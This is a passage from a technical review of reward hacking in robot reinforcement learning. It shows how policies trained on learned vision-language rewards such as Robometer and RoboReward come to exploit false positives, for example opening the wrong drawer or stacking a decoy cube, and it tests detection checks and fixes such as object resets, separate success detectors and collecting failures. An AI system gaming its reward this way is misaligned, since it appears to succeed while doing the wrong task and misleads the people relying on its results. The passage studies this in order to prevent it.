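They compared the check's predictions with the results of nine training studies. The last column shows how much more wrong-object failures rose than they did with training on the simulator's true measure of the task. The "reset" versions of Robometer score images in which the simulator has returned any objects not named in the instruction to their starting positions.

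| Task | Reward | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before and after | Excess over true reward, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | Rise | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | Rise | 14% → 26% | 9.7 |
| Drawer | Robometer's published recipe | Rise | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer, after earlier reward training | Robometer | Rise | 17% → 20% | 5.3 |
| Drawer | Robometer, reset | No rise | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
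| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position | Robometer | Rise | 20% → 69% | 68.8 |
| Stacking, target in the favoured position | Robometer | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | Robometer | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position | Robometer, reset | No rise | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were correct, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The other two were for the drawer studies with ordinary Robometer, in the first and fourth rows. This is a strong record, but it covers only two tasks, and none of the nine studies used an embedding distance.

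The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. In simulation, the labels can come from the simulator's record of where the objects are, but on a real robot a person has to watch the videos to label them. Luo and colleagues also scored 120 videos of the untrained policy on the real arm. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all rollouts, so the check predicted a rise in these failures there too, although only ten of the videos showed one.

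The difficult part is deciding which rollouts a failure can replace, because its reward should be compared with theirs. In the drawer task, a failure can replace any rollout. In the stacking task, the policy chooses between the cubes mostly by position, so a decoy stack can replace only a target stack. With the target in the favoured position, the average reward was 0.52 for decoy stacks, 0.73 for target stacks and 0.34 for all rollouts. Comparing decoy stacks with all rollouts would have wrongly predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. With two decoy colours, the researchers also had to account for the policy making the same choice of position for both. Checking each colour separately would have given the wrong prediction for one of them.

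Someone must also name the failure types in advance, and the initial policy must already produce them. If a failure occurs in one in 200 rollouts, it has a 55% chance of not appearing in 120 rollouts and an 8% chance of not appearing in 512. Training can also create failures that the initial policy never produced. The comparison of means holds only for weak optimisation, so it helps to check the top-ranked rollouts as well.

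### 6. Measure true outcomes during training

Checking whether a policy is exploiting its reward requires a measure independent of the score it maximises, such as a simulator's object positions, a sensor on the drawer or the judgement of a person who doesn't see the scores. Success rate alone is not enough, because Luo and colleagues saw success and wrong-drawer failures rise together. Counting only failures misses the rollouts in which the robot opens both drawers and still succeeds. When the team counted every rollout that opened the upper drawer further, whether or not it succeeded, the share rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and by 5.0 points with the true reward.

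Small samples can easily miss such changes. A rise from 14% to 25% is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only with about 100 labelled rollouts before training and another 100 after it.

The highest-scoring rollouts are worth reviewing separately, because training favours them most. In the study that began with earlier reward training, wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of the 20,992 rollouts but 61% (156) of the 256 that Robometer scored highest. The other 100 were successes. Watching a few dozen of the top videos would have exposed the problem, whereas a random sample would have shown mostly harmless failures. Because the top rollouts are selected by score, they can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

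Tracking how far the robot has moved from familiar data also helps. For an embedding-distance reward, one measure is the nearest-neighbour distance that DistAL uses, computed between the robot's current image and the encoder's training images. If this distance grows while the score improves, the encoder is increasingly extrapolating. A small distance doesn't prove that an image is familiar, because the encoder may place unfamiliar images close to familiar ones.

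The distance between the current policy and the initial one is another incomplete measure. In the same study, Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as Robometer training moved the policy further from its start. But policies trained on a classifier of true success moved slightly further without an increase in wrong-drawer failures. A large distance is therefore a reason to label more rollouts, but it doesn't by itself show exploitation.

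### Symptoms and confirming tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The distance often rises during successful videos | Noise, or a task that requires the robot to back away | Film a motionless scene and compare the fluctuations |
| VOC is high, but failures score as well as successes | The score follows elapsed time or the arm's pose | Score a rollout with the same arm movement but an object that doesn't move |
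| The score changes when the task's state doesn't | Sensitivity to the camera, lighting, wording or choice of goal image | Change one of these at a time and score the same state again |
| The overall AUROC is high, but one failure becomes more common | Easy failures dominate the average | Calculate the AUROC for each type of failure |
| Success and wrong-object failures rise together | The reward registers the action but not the object | Change only the object in the instruction or goal image and score the same videos again |
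| The score rises, but true success stays flat or falls | The policy is exploiting false positives | Watch the highest-scoring rollouts and label them without seeing the scores |
| A planner does worse when it compares more candidates | A larger search finds larger errors in the distance or the world model | Execute the chosen plans, then compare the predicted embeddings with the real ones and the distances with the true outcomes |
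| The score improves as images become less familiar | The encoder is extrapolating | Label a sample of the least familiar images and compare their scores with the true state |

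## Making the reward harder to exploit

If a test finds failed attempts that receive high rewards, a researcher can change either the reward or the way the robot is trained to maximise it. Most of the fixes below were developed for success classifiers or general reward models, not for distances to a goal image.

### Retraining on the robot's own attempts

An earlier method called VICE (variational inverse control with events) retrains a success classifier while the robot practises, and treats every image the robot has visited as a failure. Singh and colleagues combined VICE with their questions to a person:

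1. A person supplies photographs of the finished task, 80 for each real task.
2. The robot practises and stores every image it sees.
3. The classifier learns to tell the photographs from the stored images.
4. The policy trains to raise the classifier's score.
5. At fixed intervals, a person sees the image with the highest score since the last question. If it shows a success, it joins the photographs.
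6. The process repeats from step 2.

The classifier estimates the probability that an image s belongs to the photographs as

D(s, a) = exp(f(s)) / (exp(f(s)) + π(a | s))

where f(s) is the reward and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a. A photograph comes without an action, so the algorithm draws one from the current policy.

Suppose the robot learns that holding its arm in front of the camera scores well. It does this more often, so more of the resulting images enter the stored set, and the next classifier scores them lower. A classifier trained only once would keep rewarding them.

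The original VICE needed millions of steps and about 50,000 success images for camera-based tasks. The version by Singh and colleagues reuses old experience and learned three tasks on a real arm in 1.5 to 4 hours each. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Classifier trained once | With questions | With visited images as failures | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
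| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Percentages from ten trials are rough, but simulation showed a similar pattern. With five runs per method, the combined method learned to open a door on almost every attempt, while the classifier that was trained only once failed in four of its five runs.

Some stored images show real successes, and the algorithm labels these as failures too. This does little harm if the successes look like the photographs. Suppose an ordinary classifier trains on equal numbers of photographs and stored images, and a fraction ρ of the stored images are successes that look just like the photographs. The best possible classifier gives a success a score of 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.91 if a tenth of the stored images are successes and 0.5 if all of them are. Failures still score close to zero, so successes keep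 the highest reward.

A success that looks unlike any of the photographs is a bigger problem. If the photographs show the book only in the left slot, every image of it in the right slot counts as a failure. Singh and colleagues avoided this by photographing the book in both positions. The questions can also correct the mistake, but only while images of the book in the right slot still score high enough for one to be chosen.

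One labelled success may not be enough to correct the reward. In the bookshelf task, the robot stored about 19,000 images. If training draws half its examples from 81 photographs and half from these stored images, about 235 nearly identical stored images cancel out one labelled success. Singh and colleagues did not measure how often real successes lost reward in this way.

A distance reward can use the same data. Failed states the robot has reached could serve as negatives when the encoder is retrained, or a small classifier on top of a frozen embedding could learn to reject them. In both cases, the reward changes during practice, so scores from different weeks can't be compared.

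### Choosing near-misses in advance

A person can also collect difficult failures before training. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained a real arm on four insertion tasks, including pushing a memory module into a motherboard. For each task, an operator steered the robot through short attempts and held down a button whenever the task was complete. This produced about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images.

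The operator deliberately included failures that look almost right, such as a module that is only partly inserted, sits unevenly or touches the wrong slot. Touching the wrong slot is close to a wrong-object failure. A classifier trained on these images gives a reward of 1 when its estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. Johannsmeier and Narang consider the near-misses important for reducing false positives.

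These labels are more reliable than those in VICE, and the classifier stays fixed during practice. But each task needs its own classifier, and a fixed classifier cannot learn from failures the operator did not anticipate. An operator also watched the training and could take over, but these corrections went into the policy's training data, not the classifier's.

TimeRewarder's reversed frame pairs need no operator, but they cannot supply a failure such as a module in the wrong slot.

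### Staying near the data

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and uses a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. A stronger penalty reduces the change in how often each outcome occurs but does not reverse it, so a failure that scores above average still becomes more common.

Luo and colleagues measured this in the drawer task with Robometer, a general reward model rather than an embedding distance. They started from the policy that had earlier reward training and tested it at four points. The table shows changes from that starting policy in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

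| Training rounds | KL divergence per decision | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Throughout training, wrong-drawer failures rose about half as much as successes did. Stopping earlier would have avoided some of these failures, but it would also have given up a similar share of the successes. A KL penalty works better when the false positive is rare and successes are already common at the start of training.

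Reweighting recorded data has the same limitation. It worked for VIP's drawer task because the useful steps scored higher than the useless ones. If the recordings contain wrong-object failures with high scores, the policy learns to imitate those too. Luo and colleagues trained one of their starting policies on recordings weighted by Robometer's score, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 1 to 7 in 32 rollouts. The sample is small, but it shows that training only on recorded data does not guarantee safety.

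DistAL's penalty for unfamiliar images does not address this problem either, because opening the wrong drawer can look entirely familiar.

An ensemble, meaning several reward models trained separately, can make the reward more cautious. One common rule subtracts the models' disagreement from their average score:

reward = mean − k · standard deviation

If three models score a rollout at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. With k = 1, one standard deviation is subtracted from the mean, so the reward is 0.24. If all three models score a rollout at 0.6, the reward is 0.6. For a distance reward, the ensemble could be several encoders.

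Combining reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward-8B come from different research groups, but before training, both scored the wrong drawer almost as high as success. RoboReward-8B's mean score was 0.95 for both outcomes. Combining them cautiously would probably still reward the wrong drawer.

### Letting a separate detector decide success

SRPO and TimeRewarder guide the robot with a learned reward and use the simulator to check whether it has succeeded. On a real robot, a learned detector usually has to do that check.

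A success detector doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the reward. Robometer's published training recipe uses one model as both detector and reward, and in Luo and colleagues' drawer rollouts, the model's success threshold accepted most wrong-drawer failures. It also accepted them earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for real successes. The recipe subtracts 1 at each step and adds the predicted progress, so a failure that ends the attempt early also receives a smaller total penalty.

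As a result, a success received a higher total reward than a wrong-drawer failure in only 12.5% of pairs. With the final success probability alone, the figure was 19.5%. Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 made little difference.

A detector with different training data worked much better. Luo and colleagues trained it on 384 rollouts labelled by the simulator, 91 of them successes. A weighted sum of 256 numbers, computed from the embeddings of the policy's own cameras, was enough to predict success. Most of the rollouts came from policies in development, including some trained on learned rewards, so the detector's training data included the failures that such rewards produce.

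The researchers tried the detector alone and multiplied by Robometer's score. The table shows changes in percentage points after 40 rounds, again starting from the policy with earlier reward training.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Detector | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × detector | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| True completion, rewarded at each step | +13.3 | −1.6 |

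The detector prevented the increase in failures, but combining it with Robometer brought no further benefit. Luo and colleagues also found no benefit from combining a detector with LIV's cosine similarity, an actual embedding similarity, in the task with a blue decoy cube. After training on LIV alone, the policy succeeded in 16 of 256 tests. It succeeded in 224 when the reward was LIV multiplied by the detector's output, and in 225 with the detector alone. This detector needed 2,536 labelled rollouts, far more than the one for the drawer.

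These starting policies succeeded in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, so a detector alone gave them enough to learn from. A distance reward should matter more when successes are rare.

### Removing the wrong object's movement

Luo and colleagues also changed the images that Robometer scores, which requires no success labels. A wrong-drawer failure earns reward because a drawer moves, so they removed the visible result of that movement:

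1. Run the rollout in simulation and save the full state at each of the eight frames that Robometer scores.
2. Restore each saved state, but return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position.
3. Render the eight frames again.
4. Score them with the same Robometer and the same instruction.

The robot and the named object stay where the rollout left them. In the initial policy's rollouts, this lowered the average score for the wrong drawer from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

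Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking task with the decoy in the favoured position, successes rose from 24 out of 128 to between 102 and 106 in the three runs, and the robot never stacked the wrong cube.

The policies trained in simulation kept this advantage on the real arm. Over 120 trials, they opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores, a difference of 13.3 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 23.3). Success rates were about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5%.

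Two simpler versions failed. Rendering the images again without resetting anything still produced 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 tests, so the improvement came from the reset. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm also withheld reward from successful attempts, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. After training on this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

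Another idea was to subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". The difference ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure in only 19% of pairs, because naming the top drawer raised the scores of rollouts that opened the middle drawer.

The method needs a simulator during training, because a real drawer in an existing video can't be moved back to its starting position. It also needs a list of the objects named in the instruction. Some tasks require the robot to move an unnamed object out of the way, and resetting that object could put it back in the middle of the robot's hand. Failures can also still occur with the correct object.

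The same reset should work with an embedding distance, provided the goal image also shows the unnamed objects in their starting positions. The reset would not stop the robot from collecting reward by matching the arm's pose in the goal image. Hu and colleagues' removal of the robot's pixels is more relevant to that problem.

### Replacing the distance with a general reward model

A general reward model scores a video against an instruction, without separate training for each task. RoboReward is a vision-language model fine-tuned to give a score from 1 to 5. According to *Robometer*, RoboReward's roughly 45,000 training examples come from robot demonstrations and from tests that people scored. Another model creates failure examples by writing new instructions that the robot in the video did not carry out.

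Robometer is built on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Its training set contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failures. The model learns jointly to predict how far the task has progressed at each frame, whether it is complete, and which of two videos follows the instruction better. Comparing videos makes failed recordings usable, because nobody has to decide whether a failed attempt was 30% or 60% complete.

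The pairs come from three sources:

- two attempts at the same task, of which one went better
- two videos of different tasks, where only one matches the instruction and the other gets a progress target of zero
- a successful video and a version of it that runs partly backwards

The researchers tested each part of this training by ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties, a τ of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the correct order.

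| Training | τ, unseen simulated tasks | τ, new real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

On the same real scenes, the two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so Robometer's advantage comes partly from its method and partly from its larger dataset.

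The gains also held when training on a real arm. Training with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the rates were 70% and 20%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

The main comparisons in *Robometer* are with other reward models, so they do not show how much Robometer improves on distance to a goal image. There is some evidence that it improves on similarity to a sentence, since it found more relevant clips than SigLIP when searching a collection of robot recordings and separated successes from failures much better than LIV in RoboValue's tests.

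In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Robometer still rewarded the robot for choosing the wrong drawer. The way it pairs videos with instructions during training may explain part of this. If an instruction about the middle drawer is paired with a video of a robot wiping a table, the model can reject the pair without learning the difference between "middle" and "top". Luo and colleagues therefore recommend adding videos of failures in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

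RoboReward's rewritten instructions could supply such examples, but RoboReward made the same error. Robometer's training data also include RoboReward's recordings, but these make up only about 4% of them. Objects that look different may be easier to tell apart than drawers that differ only in position, which could be why Robometer did well in its own picking task.

### Collecting more failures

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models give rewards that are too high because they are trained on too few real failures. Robot datasets are mainly meant for imitation, so researchers usually remove failed attempts before release. Artificial failures, such as shuffled or reversed demonstrations, do not reproduce the mistakes a policy makes as it keeps reacting to its own errors.

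They tested this with GVL, which prompts a vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score each frame. Adding written descriptions of common failures to the prompt made little difference. Adding videos of those failures improved agreement with people's rankings by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10%, but only when the prompt also showed how the reward should change during a failed attempt.

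The failure examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so these results show that a model can use examples of a known failure, but not that it will recognise a new one. Robometer's ablation is stronger evidence because including failed attempts improved rankings on tasks outside the training set.

One objection is that estimating the reward model's uncertainty would be easier and safer than collecting failures. Tian and colleagues reply that nobody can calibrate a false-positive rate from successes alone. Another objection is that cameras do not show forces or touch. They reply that people watching the same videos notice the failures. This answer works for a spill or a collision, but not for a loose grasp that looks correct.

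The harder problem is the time and labor needed to collect failed attempts. A language model can produce thousands of bad answers in parallel, but a robot has to carry out each bad attempt, and someone then has to reset the scene and judge the result. Tian and colleagues therefore ask laboratories and companies to release the failures that already occur during testing and normal use, and to generate others in simulation. They give priority to failures that appear to make progress, since these are the ones current reward models most often score too high.
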